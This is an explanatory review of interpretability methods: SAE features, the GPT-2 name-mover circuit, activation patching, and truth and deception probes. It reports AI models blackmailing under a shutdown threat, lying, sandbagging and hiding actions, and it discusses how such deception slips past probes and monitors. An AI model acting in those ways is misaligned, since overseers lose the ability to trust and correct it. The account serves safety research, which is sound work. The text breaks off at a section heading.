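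Suppose a network stores "hot" and "cold" as opposite directions, and an SAE learns only "hot". A similarity measure that ignores sign would match this feature to "cold" as well. But a feature's activation can't be negative, so the feature stays at zero when the input is cold. Ablating it on those inputs changes nothing, yet subtracting its direction still steers the network towards "cold". A monitor that relied on this feature to detect cold inputs would miss them all. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal found 1 such feature among 7 matches, a sample too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

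### Looking at what a feature connects to

In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to represent green. Both had similar top-activating examples and promoted words for green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

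The two features connected to different later features. The first connected to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green", and the second to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then tested whether this information helps in general, using ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only top-activating examples and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promoted and its later connections. In a group of five, that improvement moves the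 right feature from about 2.8th place to 2.4th on average, which is not yet accurate enough to replace an experiment.

The researchers used the same approach on features related to desperation. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. The researchers present these results as preliminary. Amplifying a feature shows that it can cause blackmail, but to find out whether it caused a real incident, an investigator would also need to suppress it in that incident and see whether the behaviour stopped.

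## A GPT-2 circuit found on one sentence template

Calling a circuit "how the model does" a task is a mistake when researchers found it with one kind of prompt and one kind of intervention. The best-known circuit in a language model explains how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Later work found that the circuit's score depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model, and that the simple procedure attributed to the circuit does not explain how the model completes slightly longer sentences.

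### The task and the circuit

The sentence should end with Mary, the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. GPT-2 small gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, and it determines how much more likely Mary is:

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit difference)

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Every template introduced two names and then repeated one.

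They traced the circuit with a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, if an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with Paris instead of Rome, the component that produced it probably carries information about the landmark.

Wang and colleagues used a finer version called path patching, which changes what a component sends to some later components but not to others. They started at the output and worked backward through the attention heads. An attention head is a unit that draws information from chosen earlier positions in the text, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The circuit contains 26, and three types do most of the work:

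- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They find the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence. They use this signal to turn the next group of heads away from John.
- Name mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now Mary, to the output.

The circuit therefore seems to follow a simple procedure: find the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

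To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Averaging removes only what varies between sentences. All the sentences call for a name, so the ablated heads can still signal that a name comes next. The circuit explains why the model chose Mary rather than John, but not why it chose a name at all. The researchers also left the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

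### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name mover heads". They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that encourages a network to develop spares by randomly switching off parts of it.

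Backup heads make a single ablation misleading. If removing a part leaves the output unchanged, the part may have been idle, or another part may have taken over its job. Deletion tests had a similar problem with the graph that contained two patterns, either of which was enough for its class. Backup heads are harder to deal with because they change their behaviour in response to the ablation, so the researcher is no longer examining the original computation.

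One way to look for missing parts is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compare the two. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most, and found some that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The circuit was clearly missing something, despite its score of 87%. A simpler circuit without the backup heads also did about as well on the ordinary test, so that test is not enough to show whether a circuit is complete.

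### Patching a direction the model does not use

Patching can also make a part look important when the model doesn't use it. Suppose a component produces two numbers. The first varies with the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the output but is always 0. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both.

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, because a concept may correspond to a direction. Let v be the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The activations along it are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2. Patching A into B along v gives

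(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes, even though the model never uses this path on real inputs. Patching both numbers together gives (1, 0), which leaves the output at 0. A researcher who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the information that distinguishes A from B.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It calls the first number's direction "disconnected" and the second's "dormant". Real networks have many disconnected directions that could be part of such pairs. For example, each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activations are disconnected.

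They looked for a direction that GPT-2 small used to represent which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when they patched an MLP that Wang and colleagues had not found important, and when they patched the residual stream at the same layer. A reduction above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name.

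| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, so DAS can find directions that the model uses. But Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. As with saliency maps, a method that succeeds on random weights can't by itself show what the network learned.

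Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later parts of the model. A good explanation may therefore include a disconnected part, and a test that penalises disconnected parts could reject a good explanation.

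Wu, Geiger and colleagues use a small network from the original paper as their example. It turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, so the third number carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that number's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

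This calculation uses a direction shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the direction to length 1 gives patched numbers of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the problem here, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, so this network is too simple to show whether the test works.

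Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can also exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three patches of this size together could change the answer.

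In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed the model's answers about facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and these directions lost their effect in the same way. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that each direction was trained on one pair of facts and never tested on others. Their objection is a good reason not to run DAS this way, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

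Both groups agree on where the information about name order is. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search, patches changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. The MLP result shows that someone can change the output through that direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses it, whether or not we call the result an illusion. Patching the whole component takes little effort and catches many such cases, though backup parts of the model could hide a real effect.

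### Faithfulness scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% score for the whole circuit also depends on how researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated either whole heads or only the connections between them, and replaced the ablated activations with either averages or activations from another sentence. They kept the circuit's heads active either at every position in the sentence or only at the positions Wang and colleagues had specified.

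Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The circuit is a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating everything else should be the most suitable test. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across sentences before calculating a percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives the circuit a score of 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

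On single sentences, some scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. The score divides by the strength of the model's preference, so it can become very large when the model hardly prefers either name. This explains the outliers well, but not why the typical score changes with the type of ablation.

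Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer built from a known program, so they knew what each connection did. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers test it by setting its activation to zero, which destroys the positions, but not if they swap in the activation from another input, which changes nothing. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three automated search methods they tried found it perfectly.

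The question a circuit answers therefore depends on the type of ablation. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) measures how few heads, patched at the last position, are enough to carry over the effect of a different input. It finds that in GPT-2 small, three S-inhibition heads are enough at a threshold of 0.9, while no pair scores above 0.466. At a threshold of 0.95, four are needed. These results don't contradict the circuit of 26 heads, because a few heads can switch the answer while many others help to produce it.

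### Circuits from resampled data

Researchers now usually find circuits with a program that scores every connection on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Patching each connection separately would take too long, so most programs use gradients to estimate its effect.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. When they patched connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a popular gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

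They then drew 100 new datasets from each original by picking prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 would score 14/26, or 0.54. Across three models and three tasks, the average score was 0.561.

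Circuits were more stable when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799), although we might expect paraphrasing to change the circuits more than resampling does. The averages aren't fully comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task, but the pattern suggests that much of the instability comes from noisy estimates rather than real differences in how the model handles each prompt.

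The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On a task about choosing a later year, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a small Llama model. The circuits disagreed with the model's answers about equally often (20% and 19% of the time), but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other connections vary between datasets. Wu, Tonin and Cevher improved a standard estimation method by giving more weight to gradients from steps where a component's activation changes more. Circuits from resampled data then overlapped at least as much as before, and often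 more.

### Whether circuits carry over to new prompts

If the circuit finds the name that appears only once, it should fail when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested the whole model on such sentences, and it gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. The circuit helped them predict this weakness, although the model still usually got the answer right.

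Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how it did this. They inserted the sentence "Mary was happy" before the part about the drink, so that both names appeared twice. Other versions mentioned Mary a third time. The last column shows the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
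|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the whole model, the duplicate token heads receive information about both repeated names. The original circuit includes only the path from the second "John", so the ablation removes the information about Mary's repetition. The isolated circuit then rejects only John, so it gets the answer right for a reason that doesn't apply to the whole model.

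Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the longer sentences. The new circuits used all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections, and added 10 connections for each extra mention of Mary. They conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its parts do, but the three-step procedure doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The new sentences are also similar to the old ones.

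Broader tests give mixed results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) made variants of four tasks, including this one, by changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter. It compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, and counted a failure only if it was larger than the noise in the scores. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

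In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A more varied dataset doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed box questions with addition, they found one circuit that scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two, so a high score on varied prompts doesn't show that the model handles them all the same way. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, and finding a circuit for each group.

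Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a sharper split in how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for the Mary and John task also cluster by prompt format. In *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), circuits for seven tasks, such as ordering months, all passed on the prompts used to select them, but only three scored above 0.80 on new prompts.

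Some circuits do work on other templates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one for subject-verb agreement that also works on natural sentences. The circuit scored 83% on its original template and 81–88% on most altered versions, but failed when an adverb came just before the verb. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text and finds that rewording the prompt changes a circuit's connections more than its components.

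A failed search doesn't prove that a prompt needs its own circuit. In an example from *Query Circuits* (2025), a standard method found no faithful circuit for one sentence about two names, but circuits found on paraphrases of that sentence worked on the original.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes discarding unstable components by repeating the search on many random subsets of the data and keeping only those that would stay in the circuit after any limited number of changes to the dataset. This protects against a few unusual prompts, but it can't guarantee anything about a format that is very different from every prompt in the dataset.

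Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that nobody can reliably predict what steering a circuit will do on unseen templates, because a task can take countless forms. The agreement circuit suggests that their view is too pessimistic for some tasks, but the warning matters for safety. If a developer disables a circuit for deceptive answers, the model might stop giving such answers only on the kind of prompt used to find the circuit. The developer should test the altered model on formats not used in the search, and check whether backup heads have restored the behaviour.

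## Truth and deception probes that tracked something else

Researchers usually name a probe after its training labels. A probe trained on true and false statements is called a "truth probe", and one trained on honest and deceptive replies is called a "deception probe". But training rewards a probe only for matching the labels, so it may detect anything that correlated with them, such as the word "not", which some truth probes turned out to detect.

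### What a probe can and can't learn from its labels

Most of the probes discussed here are linear. Let a be the list of a model's activations at one position in a text. The probe's output is

p = σ(θ · a + b)

where θ · a multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b until p is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for statements labelled false. The weights θ define a direction, which researchers often call a truth direction if the probe works well.

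Suppose we train a probe on the first four statements in this table.

| Statement | In the training data | True | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The moon orbits the Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | Yes | No | No |
| The giant anteater is a fish | Yes | No | No |
| Venus is hotter than Mercury | No | Yes | No |
| The colour red makes bulls angry | No | No | Yes |

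A probe for truth and a probe for widespread belief would give the same answers on all four statements, so training on them can't favour one over the other, even with thousands more like them. Distinguishing the two probes requires statements like the last two, where truth and widespread belief differ.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain why such statements are hard to collect. Researchers need examples they can label with confidence, and those tend to be easy to verify and widely accepted. A probe could therefore do very well by detecting "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" or "true and contains no negation". Like the dataset-level concepts in BERT, each would match the label in one collection of sentences but might fail to in another.

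### Searching for knowledge without labels

People also can't label statements when they don't know the answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a probe to minimise

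loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards it for bringing one of the two outputs close to 0.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be this consistent. They tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

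They then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector should behave like this, finding the right answer even when the model stops giving it. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

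### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether its text contains the word "banana", and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

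which is the lowest possible. A perfect banana detector therefore scores as well as a perfect truth detector. The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce a banana detector, or that a linear probe could be one, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

Researchers asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two simpler methods that also use no labels classified the reviews well without the extra word, but with it their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many CCS probes identified the extra word 100% of the time, while others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

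In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. With a model that had extra training to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when the prompt emphatically repeated her opinion several times.

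In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion on the text at hand. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. The two simpler methods mostly kept giving the right answer.

A real dataset may have a prominent feature, less obvious than "Banana", that nobody has noticed. Ordinary changes to the prompt also affected the probes. On questions about common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally improved the probes' accuracy. If the probes were detecting the model's knowledge, this instruction should make no difference. The underlying problem, according to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired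 texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same caution to their own labels. They point out that the "Alice" probes may not represent Alice's opinion and could instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her line matches the one at the end of the prompt.

### Negation, and what belief would require

Besides CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained with labels. They rebuilt a set of probes by Azaria and Mitchell, using the language model LLaMA 30B, and tested them on topics left out of training. Accuracy on scientific facts was 81–83%. When they negated the same kind of statement, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy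 on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

CCS did no better on simple statements and their negations, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. Probes on the last layer gave an average output of 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, although only about half of each group was true. The probes had achieved a low loss by detecting negation, which the subtraction step was supposed to hide.

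Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The person can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts or act on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they propose three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must carry information about whether statements are true, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

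Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. Tracking what is true could help a model predict the next word, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies.

### Truth directions that survive negation

Later probes did much better. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes in LLaMA-2 models on statements and their opposites. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its counterpart with "smaller" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two kinds of statement seem to share little except being true or false.

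Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns a high probability to "France", which makes the statement false, so true negated statements tend to be unlikely. For negated Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like these, so likelihood can't explain the truth probes' success.

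To test whether the model used the direction, they added it to the activations on false statements, or subtracted it on true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. A score of 1 means the model judged the altered false statements true as confidently as it judged unaltered true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for making true ones seem false. This is good evidence for the second of Harding's conditions. But a direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth. A direction can therefore change a model's judgements of truth without being a truth direction.

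Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The last two rows of the table above would still be a fair test of their probes.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why earlier probes had failed on negation. They found that a statement's activations are roughly

a = μ + τ t_G + τ k t_P

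where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and k is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P reverses when the statement contains a negation.

As a made-up example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). True ordinary statements then lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). A probe trained only on these might use the weights (1, 2), which give 5 for true statements and −5 for false ones. But true negated statements lie at (1, −2), where the same weights give −3, so the probe classifies them as false. A probe that used only the first coordinate would classify every statement correctly, and training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to learn such a probe.

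With this approach, Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy on topics left out of training. Accuracy fell to 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. They also tested the probe on lies that LLaMA3-8B told in role-play, for example as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. On 104 replies that were clearly true or clearly lies, the probe was 95% accurate (94% in the published version), compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. They caution that they tested few kinds of statement and a limited set of scenarios, and that the method may need more work for longer texts and larger models.

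### From false statements to deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on deception. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they used Llama-3.3-70B and tested whether the probes carried over to new situations, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety tests (sandbagging). An ordinary linear probe distinguished deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception better than a probe based on SAE features did. Other researchers have since reused the test sets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), for example, trains on role-playing and tests on insider trading and sandbagging.

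Researchers usually report a deception probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. But anyone using a probe as a monitor has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, a million honest replies would set off 20,000 alarms, so the threshold has to be strict.

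A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. A detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9% at the 2% false-alarm rate.

The name "deception probe" is easy to misread here because the agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what the agents had done. The probe may help spot suspicious records, but it provides no information about Gemini's internal state.

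### New kinds of lie

A probe's score on the kind of lie it was trained on is a poor guide to its score on other kinds. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains models' replies labelled as honest or as one of several kinds of lie. According to *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's main finding was that detectors failed to generalize from one kind of lie to another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the benchmark to train a probe on one kind of lie and test it on up to three others, depending on which data are available for each model. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build better detectors on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench, according to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*.

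Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models lied without copying a script. They trained Gemma 3 language models, rather than linear probes, to detect the lies. On the kinds of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied.

Detectors carried over best between similar settings. One trained on a model falsely denying that it could do a task with text-based pictures also worked on deliberately bad chess moves. Both are examples of sandbagging, or pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. This suggests that the detectors learned the features of each setting rather than what deception has in common across settings.

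The labels may be part of the problem. Hopkins and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally, but about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. A model that agrees with a user's mistake may be unsure rather than lying, and a detector trained on such cases may learn only to recognise agreement.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found in *Did you lie?* that many earlier models built to test lie detection did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said. This makes both good and bad results from those models hard to interpret. To try to fix this, they trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning.

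They compared four detectors, including two probes. In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had led the model to lie. Both probes did much worse on the models with hidden beliefs. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest replies. That figure overstates the judge's general accuracy, because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

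Better training can recover some of the lost performance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested new probes on seven of these model types and reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best probe from Cooney and colleagues. Simpler linear probes that read a single deeper layer reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86, so much of the gain came from the probe's design. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier figure averages over two base models and the new one uses only one. Both teams also trained a separate probe for each model, so the result doesn't show that a single probe would work on all of them.

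*SynthDeception* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, also reports that probes from the same project could detect deception and sabotage better than leading monitors that see only a model's actions. The results are strongest when researchers test a probe on the model and the kind of behaviour it is meant for.

### Role-play and misleading truths

When a model plays a conspiracy theorist, it is harder to say whether a truth probe should follow the facts or the character's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 replies from models playing characters who deny plain facts. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false replies both came from the same character. This comparison is the fairest, because if only the false replies come from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can succeed by detecting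 the character. The paper, which Bürger co-authored, calls current lie-detection probes "far from reliable".

A truth probe can also track the beliefs of a character the model is playing without measuring what produces the model's answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41–89% of that period's false beliefs true, up from 3–6%, and the truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the change in the answers by only 0–13%, which suggests that the models hardly used those directions to produce them. Ghosh is more confident of the effect than of the explanation.

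*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. It also finds that the direction separating falsehoods people believed in a given era from other falsehoods is almost at right angles to the truth direction. This is some evidence that models can represent truth and belief separately, even though many training sets don't distinguish between the two.

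A probe that detects falsehood perfectly could still miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. An estate agent asked about termites could mislead a buyer in this way by truthfully answering "The last inspection found nothing" when that inspection was ten years ago.

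### What a silent probe is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model deceived its user during a task, and a probe raises no alarm. For simplicity, this example treats the rates from *AgentDecept* as rates for whole tasks. If the probe catches 56.8% of deception with 2% false alarms, the lack of an alarm lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 4.7%. If it catches 18.9% with 1% false alarms, the chance falls only to 8.3%. For a kind of deception that sets off the probe no more often than honest behaviour does, the chance stays at 10%.

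When a deception probe flags nothing, that is evidence against only the kinds of deception it has been shown to catch, in that model and at that threshold. A developer who wants to rule out sandbagging needs to show that the probe detects sandbagging, and showing that it detects deception about insider trading is not enough. The same applies to an SAE feature labeled, for example, "concealment" in a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model.

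The training data also need examples that separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer will score below chance when the model is supposed to deceive, even if the model still represents the truth. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples are available, and testing one fixed direction in every context, since a probe retrained for each context could detect something different each time.

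## Internal features as safety evidence in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

If a feature labelled "concealment" fires while an AI model edits a file, we can't conclude from that alone that the model meant to deceive anyone. The feature may be responding to the topic of the text, or it may have no influence on what the model does. Misreading a feature in this way matters most when a company uses features to judge whether its own model is safe.

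In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, but held back a general release because of the model's hacking abilities. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged the model the best aligned it had trained, but early versions had sometimes taken reckless actions to finish a task, and in rare cases had hidden what they did. Researchers used SAE features and other tools to examine what those versions represented internally during these actions. They warn that the results may not describe the final model.

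### How Anthropic found and used the features

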